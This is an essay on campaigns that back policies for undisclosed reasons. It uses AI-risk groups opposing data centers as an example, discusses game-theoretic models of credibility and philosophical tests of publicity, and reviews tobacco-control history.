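# Backing policies for undisclosed reasons: what it has cost campaigns in trust, and what that means for AI risk advocacy

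## What it means to back a policy for undisclosed reasons

Campaigns sometimes back a policy for a different reason than the one they give in public. For example, a health charity may ask a city to ban smoking in restaurants because smoke harms the waiters, while mainly hoping that the ban will make smokers quit. The justification a campaign gives in public is its stated reason, and the reason that actually leads it to back the policy is its operative reason. A campaign practises instrumental advocacy when it backs a policy mainly for an operative reason that it leaves out of its public case. This can win over people whom the undisclosed reason would not have persuaded, but the campaign can lose their support, and other people's, if they find out.

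Groups that fear disaster from artificial intelligence (AI) now face this choice. An AI risk campaign is organised advocacy for policy meant to reduce catastrophic or extinction-level risks from AI. The blogger Andy Masley, who shares the fear, lists the main dangers: people using powerful systems as weapons, societies gradually coming under the control of automated processes nobody understands, a permanent totalitarian government, and AI systems pursuing their own goals in ways that kill people. Campaigners' demands range from safety rules for the most capable models to a halt in their development.

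Few voters start from those arguments. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that political support for regulating AI comes mostly from other concerns, and that a mass movement would have to draw on fear of job loss, environmental worry, inequality and dislike of technology companies. Local opposition to data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, has blocked or delayed dozens of projects, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). A group that wants to slow AI can find allies among people with these other concerns.

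### One ban, five ways to back it

Suppose a county board will soon vote on a ban on new data centers. Residents want the ban because they fear for their wells. A group from outside the county wants it because it hopes to slow AI. (Plenty of people with the same worry would stay at home. The forum post *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* doubts that even a national moratorium, a temporary legal halt to building, would slow development much.)

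The group could simply tell the board that it thinks AI is moving too fast, expects the ban to help a little, and is glad to support residents who have come about their water. This would be an open alliance, in which the partners have different reasons and state them publicly. Karpf is roughly this open about his motives in *The data center bankshot*, where he argues for local data center fights. He hopes the friction will burst the AI investment bubble and reduce the political power of the people running the companies, and he writes that energy use would not make the top ten of his own worries about AI. His concern is the industry's power rather than extinction, but readers who dislike his motive know what it is and can discount his advice accordingly.

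The group could instead lead with its concern about water. Its members do care about the aquifer, they mention it first because board members care too, and they talk freely about AI when anyone asks. This is selective emphasis, which means leading with one sincerely held reason because it persuades, without hiding the others. Almost all advocacy involves some of it.

If the group is instead indifferent to water, but talks only about water and never mentions AI, it is engaged in instrumental advocacy. This is the hardest version to judge, because each figure the group cites is accurate and it may never say anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that the other person believe it. Silence does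 not meet that definition. But a speaker can also deceive with true statements, which philosophers call paltering. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary, who went on a date with Valentino the night before, truthfully answers that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks.

"The wells in this county are falling" can mislead the way Mary's answer does, if the group says it so that the board will infer why the group came. "We are here because the wells are falling" is a plain lie if the group came for another reason, even if the wells are falling. A campaign can therefore be untruthful about its reasons even when everything it says about the problem is true.

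In the fourth version, the group cites water figures it knows are wrong, so it lies about the policy's effects as well. Whether a group is lying depends on what it believes, so repeating a wrong number in good faith is a mistake, while inventing one is a lie even if the number happens to be right. Water statistics leave a lot of room between honest mistakes and lies. ISACA's *AI's environmental impact is harder to measure than it looks* distinguishes three uses of water that a total might include, and warns that people who don't specify what they are counting can skew the result in either direction. Masley, who has spent much of his time correcting such figures, says he knows of no AI safety group that spreads false ones and that nobody senior in that community has ever asked him to keep quiet. This is one insider's testimony, but he was well placed to encounter such pressure if it existed.

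Finally, the group could stay away from the hearing and pay for a residents' association that does not name its funder. The association would then be a front group, an organisation that presents itself as independent while an undisclosed sponsor funds or directs it. The residents who speak may be sincere, and right about the water, but the association still misleads people about who is backing them. Printing the sponsor's name on the leaflets would end the deception.

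Real cases do not always fit one of these categories. The forum post *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* does not support a data center moratorium as good policy but can tolerate parts of one if it strengthens the bloc opposed to AI. The post imagines asking a county commissioner to slip a clause into a local ban, forbidding companies to ship untested AI models there. Anyone could read the post and the clause, but the post says most voters might not know or think about the clause, and few of them will read the forum. Publishing the motive there is not enough, because disclosure has to reach the people who are deciding.

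A group can also conceal how much it wants. It might ask for modest testing rules while privately wanting all AI development to stop. Leahy and Gabe complain that people who work on AI safety do this, and urge a norm of publicly stating one's true beliefs about serious matters.

### When silence becomes a secret

No one discloses everything, so an omission by a campaign proves little on its own. In *Secrets vs. Lies*, Mahon distinguishes reticence from secrecy by whether the speaker believes the missing fact is relevant to the purpose of the exchange. A passenger who chats with a stranger on a plane and doesn't mention his salary is being reticent, and he needs no excuse because his salary has no bearing on the conversation. Someone who discusses with a friend how to spend a free afternoon, and holds back news of a gallery the friend would love, is keeping a secret. On Mahon's account, secrecy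 always needs a justification, though a weaker one than a lie needs, and it often has a good one, as with a surprise party or a secret ballot.

A campaign's real reason for opposing a project matters more to a county hearing once anyone starts to bargain. If the developer offers a cooling system that draws almost nothing from the wells, the residents may be satisfied, but a group that wants to slow AI will go on opposing the project. A board that thought water was the group's real concern will have misjudged what would settle the dispute. Without bargaining, one can reasonably argue that the reason is irrelevant, because the aquifer holds the same amount of water whoever brings it up and the board can check the figures for itself. That argument probably covers many cases of selective emphasis, though the board still relies on the group to some extent to choose the evidence, since a part-time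 official will not read every study. Mahon also raises a question of fairness, asking whether the speaker would want to know the reason if they were the listener. Campaigners who demand to see who funds their opponents have shown that they would.

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, studied true but misleading statements in negotiations and found that people judge them more harshly when they answer a direct question than when the speaker volunteers them. One co-author was Francesca Gino, and Harvard investigators found research misconduct in other work of hers. Many Co-Authors is a site where Gino's collaborators record who handled which data. In its entry on this paper, *Living #49*, three of the other four authors state that she took part in data collection only for one pilot study, and the fourth does not know. The county board may therefore judge a group more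 harshly for talking about water when asked "Why are you here?" than for raising water unprompted.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The best-known account of mixed motives behind one rule comes from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review proposed regulations. He expected companies to welcome his attacks on costly rules, but some feared he would succeed. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained why. A rule that burdens an industry can also protect its existing firms from competitors, while citizens think it serves only the public interest.

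His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws removed their legal competition for a day.

Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle described what each group contributes. The Baptists make a visible moral case, which lets a politician vote for the rule with pride. The bootleggers, who are much less visible, put some of their expected profit into politics. Yandle claims that lasting social regulation needs both, because neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. The Baptists also monitor, unpaid, whether the authorities enforce the law.

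Nobody in this story has to lie. The Baptists conceal nothing, and the bootleggers can keep quiet because someone else is making the argument. The two groups never need to meet. In the county, the equivalent of the bootlegger would be a company that already owns a data center there and would benefit from a ban on new ones. An AI risk group that stayed silent while the residents argued for the ban would be in the same position, with the large difference that it believes the ban serves everyone. That difference matters morally, but it matters less to the board, which in either case hears only one of the reasons behind support for the ban.

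Yandle later noticed that some bootleggers had put on "Baptist costumes" by making the moral case themselves. In the late 1990s, members of Congress from oil-producing areas were attacking the corn ethanol subsidy. The National Corn Growers Association, which had not previously needed a climate argument to defend the subsidy, celebrated Earth Day 1998 by praising ethanol's effect on global warming, and the subsidy survived. If Yandle reads the growers correctly, this was instrumental advocacy. But he infers their motive from what they stood to gain, and growers who profit from ethanol may also worry about the climate.

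Yandle finds a better clue in the details of a rule. He observes that Baptists might support restrictions on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers would not, because they want to reduce competition without reducing drinking. When two motives would favour different versions of a policy, the version a campaign fights for is some evidence of which motive drives it. The cooling system in the county example is the same kind of test.

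In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later government economist found the same pattern under several administrations, though the moral, or "Baptist," arguments that won varied greatly.

### What to ask of a case

Stories about hidden motives tend to mix up separate issues. Whether a campaign was honest is a different issue from whether it was correct, and a law may survive a scandal that ruins its sponsor. We can separate these issues by asking six questions.

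1. What reason did the campaign state, and to whom? A reason in a members' newsletter may never have reached the legislature.
2. What was the operative reason, and how do we know? Internal documents and admissions are strong evidence. The details of the policy a campaign fought for are weaker evidence, and the fact that someone stood to gain is weaker still.
3. Was the stated reason true? If the wells really are falling, the case for protecting them outlives the reputation of whoever made it.
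4. How did exposure come? Exposure is the point at which an undisclosed reason or sponsor becomes publicly known, whether through a leak, a lawsuit, a reporter or the campaign's own confession.
5. What happened to the policy?
6. What happened to trust, both in the campaign and in its neighbours? When groups that concealed nothing lose trust because another group's concealment came out, the loss is a spillover of distrust.

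The last question is usually the hardest to answer because officials who stop returning calls rarely say why, whereas a repeal has a known date.

### Missing cases and unproven charges

Outsiders cannot distinguish a campaign that successfully hides its reason from a sincere one, so histories of concealment include only the cases that someone discovered. Suppose a hundred campaigns hide their reasons, ten are exposed, and eight of those ten lose their allies as a result. A historian who collects the known cases will find that concealment led to lost allies eight times in ten, although it did so in only eight of the hundred campaigns.

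A campaign deciding whether to disclose its reasons needs to estimate both how likely exposure is and how much damage it would do. Formal models of credibility make this trade-off precise. Case histories are mainly evidence about the damage, and they probably overrepresent dramatic cases, because an exposure that nobody minded gives people little to write about.

Nobody knows how many cases are missing. Rogers and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people are poor at detecting deception face to face, which suggests that many are. But campaigns have staff, donors and email archives, so they have more ways to leak than a lone negotiator does. Because of the bias, the known cases may overstate how much hiding a reason harms a campaign on average, but this is not evidence that secrecy helped the unknown campaigns.

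The opposite error is to treat a motive as exposed because an opponent has alleged it. Such allegations are common in AI politics. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that pro-AI groups blame foreign social media accounts for stirring up opposition to data centers. A Greenpeace researcher responds that corporations always blame "outside agitators" to dodge criticism. In *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng accuses big AI companies of stressing danger to block competing open-source projects, which is nearly identical to Yandle's bootlegger charge. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) dismisses the safety politics of both the OpenAI-backed and Anthropic-backed camps as more marketing than principle.

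Any of these charges might be right, but a commercial interest shows only that a company would gain from a policy, and the accused can hardly prove they have no hidden motive. False charges can also do damage, so a campaign that has hidden nothing may still lose trust. A drop in trust after an accusation therefore does not by itself measure how much trust is lost through concealment.

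## How hidden motives cost credibility in theory

A campaign that hides its reason for backing a policy is relying on people to keep believing it. Economists study this kind of situation with models of cheap talk, meaning advice that carries no direct penalty for the speaker, whether it is true or false. In these models, an adviser knows something useful to a decision maker, who has to act but is unsure what the adviser wants. The county board and the outside group are in roughly this position. The models help identify which facts make concealment damaging, but experiments are needed to measure how much trust people actually withdraw.

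### Building trust in order to spend it

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, asked when a decision maker should trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the decision maker wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy would also claim to be a friend, so the decision maker can learn which one the adviser is only from what the adviser does.

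In each round of the game, the adviser learns a fact and reports it truly or falsely, the decision maker acts on the report, and then the truth comes out. A friend always reports truthfully. An enemy would gain from a lie, but lying would reveal him as an enemy, and nobody would listen to him again. So he compares what he would gain by lying now with everything he could still gain later. While little is at stake, he tells the truth and his reputation grows. Once the stakes are high enough, or few rounds remain, he does better to "cash in", as Sobel puts it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe this course as typical of such models, with the adviser building trust early and then destroying it by exploiting it.

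True reports are therefore weaker evidence of friendship than they look. Suppose the decision maker thinks friend and enemy equally likely, and an enemy would lie half the time in this round. A true report raises the probability of a friend from one half to two thirds. If the stakes are so low that an enemy would certainly tell the truth, the same report leaves the probability at one half. A group that has given a county accurate figures in a dozen minor zoning disputes has given little evidence that it would be accurate when more is at stake.

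*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) works through a political example. A board, perhaps of a trade union club, appoints a chair for each of five terms. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 a term to the board. An abler rival is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board prefers and 0 if he follows the other one, and the board sees a one-in-three chance that he shares its preference. For a single term, it would appoint the safe candidate. Over five terms, it starts with the rival, because he has a reason to follow the board's policy even if he dislikes it. He gets 2 a term for keeping up the pretence, while dropping it would get him 3 that term but only 1 for each later term out of office. So he follows the board's policy for the first three terms whatever he thinks of it. If he secretly opposes it, he keeps up the pretence in the fourth term with probability one half and drops it in the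 fifth.

The board can expect a payoff of about 4.2 over the five terms, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. This is probably the best theoretical case for tolerating hidden motives, since an impostor has to do useful work to keep up appearances. A group that wants to slow AI might give a county years of sound advice about water for the same reason. But Salonen and Wiberg's board knows which term is the last, while a county board can't tell which vote the group considers worth losing its reputation over.

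Sobel's enemy also can't hide a lie, because everyone learns the truth after each round. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), Bénabou and Laroque gave the adviser imperfect information, so that a false report might be an honest mistake. An opportunistic adviser can then mislead people repeatedly without ever being fully found out. A misleading forecast of groundwater levels in 2040 is easier to pass off as an honest mistake than a false meter reading.

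### Honest advisers who shade their advice

Few campaigns want the opposite of what their audience wants. An outside group campaigning for a ban to protect wells, for example, may be happy to see the wells protected but want the ban whether or not they are in danger. Morris (2001) modelled this one-sided bias in *Political Correctness* and found that it can make a well-meaning adviser lie.

Morris's opening example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad remedy for racism. If she says so, a policy maker will take it seriously. But racists also oppose affirmative action, so the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. If she expects to give a lot more advice, she may recommend affirmative action despite believing it is a mistake. Morris assumes that she cares only about good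 decisions, now and later, so she isn't protecting her reputation out of vanity.

The formal version has two rounds. In the county example, the data center either would drain the wells (state 1) or would not (state 0), with equal probability. The adviser sees a signal that is correct with probability γ, between one half and one. A good adviser wants the board to respond correctly, while a biased adviser always wants the strongest response. The adviser announces 0 or 1, the board responds in proportion to the danger it now sees, and then the true state becomes known. The second round repeats this with a new question.

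Morris solves the game from the end. In the second round nobody has a reputation left to protect, so the good adviser reports honestly and the biased adviser says 1 regardless. If the board thinks the adviser is good with probability λ, then after hearing 1 it puts the probability of danger at

(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ).

Suppose signals are right three-quarters of the time. The board puts the probability of danger at 0.75 if it trusts the adviser completely, at 0.67 if λ is 0.8, and at its starting estimate of 0.5 if it is sure the adviser is biased. The adviser therefore benefits from having a good reputation when the second round begins.

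In the first round a biased adviser says 1 more often than a good one, so saying 1 damages an adviser's reputation even when it is true. Suppose λ is still 0.8 and the biased adviser always says 1, as Morris finds she will when both rounds matter equally to her. An adviser's reputation then falls from 0.8 to 0.75 if she warns of danger and is right, and to 0.5 if she warns and is wrong. It rises to 1 if she says the wells are safe, even if they then run dry.

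A good adviser who sees signs of danger has to weigh the board's decision today against her future influence. If that influence matters enough, she will sometimes say that the wells are safe. Warnings then look even more suspicious, because fewer of them come from good advisers, so biased advisers begin to avoid them too. Morris proves that if the second round is important enough compared with the first, the board learns nothing from the first.

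This could happen to AI risk campaigns in two ways. A hydrologist who also worries about AI might play down a real threat to an aquifer because she knows other people have used water as a pretext. Leahy and Gabe complain that some campaigners ask for less than they want. Those campaigners may be trying not to sound like people who would demand a halt whatever the evidence, though timidity or ordinary bargaining would also explain it.

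Morris does not conclude that audiences should stop caring about motives, because their suspicion also makes biased advisers moderate their claims and helps the audience learn who is biased. Those benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of the information that good advisers hold back. People do still say unwelcome things, and experts do so often. Chen and Ishida (2014) set out to explain this pattern in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*.

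The result also assumes that nobody can check the advice. If the adviser can later prove what she saw, concern for her reputation favours honesty. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* lists verifiable information among five reasons to listen to someone who is openly trying to change your mind. A group with suspect motives should therefore rely on evidence that the audience can check, such as well logs, more than on its own forecasts.

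### What one doubtful claim costs

Morris's audience updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A simpler example with invented numbers shows how quickly trust can fall. Suppose the board believes that 80 percent of the groups it hears from are candid and 20 percent are strategic, meaning they say whatever will win. The probability that a group makes a weakly supported claim, such as that a single data center will empty the county's wells, is 0.2 if the group is candid and 0.7 if it is strategic.

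Out of 100 groups, 80 are candid and 16 of those make the claim, while 20 are strategic and 14 of those make it. A group that has just made the claim is thus one of 30, of which 16 are candid:

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.16 / 0.30 ≈ 0.53.

The board's belief in the group's candour has fallen from 0.8 to 0.53 after one claim. A second such claim would lower it to about 0.25. If the group had passed up the chance to make the first claim, the board's belief would have risen to 0.91.

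No one has exposed anything at this point, and more than half of the groups now under suspicion have hidden nothing. They lose trust because they did something that is more common among strategic groups. A group does not lose trust by making a claim if the evidence for it is so good that strategic and non-strategic groups make it equally often.

The board's starting belief matters too. If a scandal in another state lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6, the same claim then lowers it to 0.30. Distrust has spilled over, since a group that had no part in the scandal now loses more credibility for the same exaggeration. More care among candid groups can also hurt the ones that slip. If candid groups make the claim with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, the claim lowers the board's belief from 0.8 to 0.36, which is a small-scale version of Morris's spiral.

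### The price of exposure

Losing the board's trust hurts a group only if it will need the board again. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, illustrates this with a seller whose customers can't judge a product before they buy it. The product sells for 1 and costs e to make well. A seller who cheats saves e once, and the customers never come back. Honesty is more profitable if the seller's discount factor is greater than e. A discount factor of 0.9 means that he values a benefit in the next period at 90 percent of the same benefit now.

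The same reasoning applies to a campaign. The following numbers are again purely illustrative. Concealing its reason gains a group 10 now. Its credibility is worth 3 in every later period, its discount factor is 0.9, and exposure, if it happens, comes at once and ends its credibility for good. The loss on exposure is then

3 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 3 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 27.

If p is the probability of exposure, the group's expected gain is 10 − 27p, which is positive when p is below about 0.37. If p is 0.25, the expected gain is 3.25.

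Suppose the group also has four allies who have concealed nothing, and each loses half as much as the group does if the concealment is exposed. The movement's total loss is then 27 + 4 × 13.5 = 81, and the threshold falls to 10/81, or about 0.12. At a one-in-four risk of exposure, concealment gives the movement an expected net loss of 10.25. When the risk is between 0.12 and 0.37, concealment can be expected to benefit the group but harm the movement. Allies who support a policy for different reasons therefore still have an interest in each other being open about those reasons.

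That conclusion assumes that only the group benefits from the win. If the ban is also worth 5 to each ally, the movement gains 30 and the threshold goes back to 0.37. The interests of the group and the movement conflict only when the damage spreads further than the benefit. That seems likely for a grant or a local victory, and less likely for a law the whole movement wants.

The assumption that exposure ends credibility for good is also harsh. Cabral points out that when even honest sellers sometimes produce a dud, a permanent boycott is wasteful, and customers do better to stay away just long enough to discourage cheating. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) finds that a threat never to listen again is also vulnerable when only one expert is available, because after a lie the two sides can agree to start afresh. In the campaign example, the group would lose about 9.3 from four periods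 of disbelief, less than the 10 it gained, so it would conceal its reason even if it were certain to be caught. Five periods would raise the loss to 11.1, more than the gain. A county board can usually get advice elsewhere, so it can refuse to listen for longer than someone who depends on one expert.

A group may also escape the penalty by changing its name. If a new name is free, Cabral's seller can cheat, close down and reopen under another one, and customers who realise this won't pay much to any newcomer. A front group set up for a fight in one county is such a newcomer, and its sponsor loses little unless somebody traces the group's funding.

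Being able to hide their role can hurt sponsors. Rasmusen considers someone who hires an expert to vouch for a message. If the listener expects the expert to have taken a bribe, the listener ignores the expert and the money is wasted, so the person paying would be better off unable to bribe anyone. By the same logic, a board that has heard of front groups will listen less to any residents' association, including those with no sponsor.

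### When little time is left

With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the group's loss on exposure drops from 27 to 3. A gain of 10 from concealment then outweighs that loss even if exposure is certain. It also outweighs the movement's total loss of 9.

People who expect AI to bring decisive events within a few years may have a discount factor like this even if they aren't impatient, because they doubt that a good reputation will be useful for long. By this argument, they have less reason to be candid than a water charity that expects to still be lobbying the same county in thirty years.

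The arithmetic is right, but it uses the same value for credibility, 3, in every period. If decisive events are close, credibility may be worth most when they arrive, because governments will have to decide quickly whether to believe warnings they can't check. Suppose the next period is the decisive one, and credibility is worth 30 in that period and 3 in each one after it. Even with a discount factor of 0.5, the group then loses 15 + 1.5 = 16.5 if it is exposed, so it should be candid if the risk of exposure is above about 0.61. The threshold for the movement is 0.20.

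This reply works only if exposure would come before the decisive moment, since a scandal afterwards would do little damage. It also assumes that today's win is not the decisive one. A group that could secure a binding international halt by hiding its reasons would have a much stronger case for secrecy than one that could only delay a few data centers in one county. So for local data center fights, the reply seems stronger than the argument it answers.

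In the last round of Morris's model, the good adviser still tells the truth because she wants the right decision, but the biased one has no future credibility to protect. When a campaign says time is running out, its audience can infer that it is near its own last round and has less reason to protect its credibility. If they suspect a hidden aim, this is when they should discount its advice most. Years of accuracy on small matters won't reassure them much, for the reason Sobel gives. Admitting an unpopular reason early, even though it loses some votes, should reassure them more, because a group that cared only about winning would be reluctant to do it.

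### The test of publicity

Concealment might be wrong even when it helps a campaign. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle the person is acting on, is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that a maxim can pass this test and still be unjust. The test also allows some secrecy, because a government can publish the rule under which it withholds certain documents without publishing the documents.

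Kant gives the example of a state that will break its promises whenever its survival depends on doing so. If the state announced this maxim, others would avoid allying with it, and Kant concludes that the maxim is illegitimate. A campaign that is candid except when it thinks everything is at stake follows much the same maxim.

Instrumental advocacy also fails the test. A group that said at the hearing, "We are talking about water because you would turn us down if we talked about AI," would not get what it came for. Selective emphasis passes, because a group loses nothing by saying, "We will start with the reason that matters most to you, and tell you our others if you ask."

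The most serious objection is that a just plan can fail when announced simply because its opponents are strong. If police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the suspects would leave before it happened. Kant accepts that a ruler with irresistible power can openly threaten rebels with death, while the rebels have to keep their plans secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this implies a despot can safely publish more of his maxims the stronger he is. Likewise, a company that can build even if the county objects would pass the test more easily than the residents trying to stop it.

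A defender of Kant's test can answer that he had an ideal, rational public in mind, which would judge whether the plan was fair rather than whether announcing it would ruin it. The test then holds up, but we have to argue about fairness directly. In the county case, the argument against concealment is still fairly strong, because the group is hiding its reason from the board, which is not its opponent and whose job is to weigh reasons.

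Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) offers a more everyday version of the test, which asks whether a justification for a lie would satisfy reasonable people, including the people lied to. Bok says would-be liars should consult their own consciences, then other people, and then consider how a wider public would respond. Bok accepts some deceptive practices, such as unmarked police cars, if a community has debated them openly and agreed to them in advance.

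But liars usually have to imagine this public, because asking the real one would reveal the secret, and someone who has already found a good excuse can easily imagine a sympathetic public. A group could partly test its plan by describing it to environmental campaigners in another state and asking whether they would feel used. If the group is reluctant to ask even them, it probably expects them to say yes.

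### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

The best-known philosophical defence of concealment comes from Henry Sidgwick, who, as a utilitarian, judged actions by how much happiness they produce. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he argued that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and that this opinion should be kept fairly secret.

His reason was that some acts are harmless only while they are rare. Society can openly permit celibacy because permission doesn't weaken most people's wish to marry. If it openly permitted lying, people's reluctance to lie would fade and lies would multiply. A useful lie should therefore stay hidden. A campaigner might likewise argue that one undisclosed motive at a county hearing does little harm to public trust and might help prevent a catastrophe.

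The philosopher David Luban calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism," because an enlightened few decide what everyone else should believe and hide that they are doing so. A utilitarian could accept that description and ask what harm it does, but would find it harder to answer the objection that the plan defeats its own purpose. Each group that reasons like Sidgwick assumes its own concealment is a rare exception, but because they all keep quiet, none knows how many others are doing the same. Lies can then multiply as Sidgwick feared, without anyone noticing until several are exposed.

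Sidgwick's defence also depends on the secret being kept, which is doubtful for people who debate strategy on public forums. It doesn't help a group that counts only its own losses, because a utilitarian has to count losses to the four allies and the county as well. In the earlier example, Sidgwick would therefore have to advise candour at any risk of exposure above 0.12, unless the ban did enough good for other people to make up the difference.

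## Case histories from tobacco: health campaigners and cigarette companies

Tobacco politics is a good test of these arguments because both sides left unusually full records. Lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, and health campaigners discussed their strategy at conferences and in journals. Both sides also supported smoking restrictions for reasons other than the ones they put first in public. Many of the campaigners' laws have lasted for decades, while California voters rejected a cigarette company's version by more than two to one.

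### Bystanders before the evidence

By the 1960s doctors knew that smoking killed smokers. That gave governments little excuse to tell adults where they could smoke, since a smoker could answer that he was harming only himself. He couldn't say that if his smoke also harmed other people. Bunk's *Nonsmokers, Unite!* recounts that in June 1975, at the Third World Conference on Smoking and Health in New York, a lawyer for the American group Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) said nonsmokers were using the law "to save their very lives" from other people's smoke.

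By 1975, researchers had measured carbon monoxide and other pollutants in smoky rooms, but no large study had linked other people's smoke to fatal disease in healthy adults. The Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, had already proposed a federal ban on smoking in public places in 1971. Bayer and Colgrove (2002), in *Science, Politics, and Ideology in the Campaign Against Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, conclude that activists used "suggestive and incomplete evidence" to push for far-reaching bans. They add that the activists did worry about nonsmokers, but also wanted to make cigarettes less socially acceptable so that fewer people would smoke. The activists emphasized the harm to bystanders because Americans dislike restrictions meant to protect people from their own choices.

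Whether the movement was engaged in selective emphasis or instrumental advocacy depended on the audience. It hardly hid its wish for fewer smokers. *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010* describes the experts at the early world conferences as more interested in ways to curb smoking than in restating its dangers. A legislator could easily have learned of that wish, but a diner who signed a petition for a smoke-free restaurant might not have known about it.

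British campaigners also wanted restrictions before they had scientific evidence that smoke harmed bystanders. In *Passive smoking and its pre-history in Britain* (1999), Berridge calls this danger a "scientific fact waiting to emerge." Berridge (2002), in *Post war smoking policy in the UK and the redefinition of public health*, found that the British ASH, a separate organisation, began arguing for restrictions in the second half of the 1970s. It mostly appealed to nonsmokers' rights, as an interwar society had done when it complained of smoke as a nuisance. A right to avoid unpleasant smoke does not depend on proof that the smoke causes cancer, so campaigners could honestly give this reason without it.

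Opponents of smoking bans tell a darker version of this history, centred on Sir George Godber, Britain's chief medical officer from 1960 to 1973. *Godber Blueprint* (2009), a post on the blog Velvet Glove, Iron Fist, credits another critic, Vincent-Riccardo Di Pierri, with finding in the conference records a plan to make smoking seem abnormal and to outlaw it everywhere outside the home. According to the post, Godber was advocating this by 1975, and campaigners planned measures against passive smoking long before anyone had evidence that it was harmful.

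The post does not quote Godber, and a sentence attributed to him, about fostering an atmosphere in which people would see smokers as injuring those around them, may be a later writer's summary. So the charge that he planned a pretext is unproven. The claim about timing is better supported, because Berridge, a historian who takes neither side, found the same order of events in Britain. But people who want a policy before the best evidence for it arrives aren't deceiving anyone, as long as they don't overstate the evidence they have.

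### The evidence arrives

In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported on more than 90,000 nonsmoking Japanese wives he had followed for 14 years. Those married to heavy smokers died of lung cancer at about twice the rate of those married to nonsmokers. Dimitrios Trichopoulos found a raised risk in Greece the same year. According to Witten's *Difficulties in Determining Health Effects Related to Environmental Smoke Exposure*, people began to take the danger of secondhand smoke seriously after these two studies.

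U.S. Surgeon General C. Everett Koop concluded in *The Health Consequences of Involuntary Smoking* (1986) that other people's smoke causes disease, including lung cancer, in healthy nonsmokers. Two years later, a British government committee accepted that it slightly increases the risk of lung cancer. The committee's chairman, Sir Peter Froggatt, said that nobody could now argue convincingly that smokers poison only themselves. Berridge observes that the new evidence on passive smoking turned a moral argument about selfish behaviour into a technical one about risk. It also revived the British campaign, which had stalled because ministers after 1979 preferred voluntary agreements with the companies.

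Koop also concluded that separating smokers from nonsmokers in the same air space might reduce exposure but would not eliminate it. If smoking sections had protected bystanders, a campaign that cared only about bystanders might have settled for them, but one that wanted smokers to quit would still have held out for a full ban. Since the sections did not fully protect anyone, both motives favoured the ban, and we can't tell from the details of the rule which one was driving the campaign.

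The evidence then faced a challenge that could have embarrassed everyone relying on it. In 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified secondhand smoke as a human carcinogen and blamed it for about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American nonsmokers. Huber, Brockie and Mahajan objected in *Smoke and Mirrors* that the agency had no definitive data showing causation and had ignored the usual criteria for establishing it. Tobacco interests sued, and in 1998 William Osteen, a federal judge in North Carolina, threw out the lung cancer findings. He ruled that the EPA had publicly committed to its conclusion before doing the research, had excluded the industry from a process that legally had to include it, and had changed its statistical standards along the way.

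An appeals court reversed Osteen's ruling in 2002, holding that courts had no power to review the EPA's report because it imposed no legal obligations on anyone. The appeals judges did not rule on Osteen's criticism that the agency had prejudged the question.

The U.S. Surgeon General's 2006 report drew on dozens of further studies and estimated that living with a smoker raises a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer by 20 to 30 percent and of heart disease by 25 to 30 percent. It found no level of exposure free of risk. If the case for indoor bans had depended on the EPA's report alone, the 1998 ruling might have undone much of it. Because other researchers had separately reached the same conclusion, campaigners could concede every complaint about the EPA and keep their argument.

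Some health campaigners had a sound case but stretched it. Michael Siegel, a tobacco control researcher, had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects of secondhand smoke exposure?* (2007), he argued that many groups were making inaccurate claims about what brief exposure does to the heart, and that this endangered the movement's credibility. He reports that colleagues called him a traitor, accused him of taking tobacco money and expelled him from an email list. This is his own account, but it closely matches Morris's model, in which honest advisers avoid saying what biased ones say. Cigarette companies were also disputing claims about secondhand smoke, so other campaigners took Siegel's doubts as evidence that he sided with the industry.

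### Parks and beaches

Once people accepted indoor smoking bans, campaigners extended them to outdoor places, where smoke disperses. *Banning Smoking In Parks And On Beaches* (Bayer and Bachynski, 2013) uses a national database to count bans covering 843 parks and 150 beaches in the United States between January 1993 and June 2011. California had the most, with 155 parks and 46 beaches. City or county governments enacted nine in ten of the beach bans.

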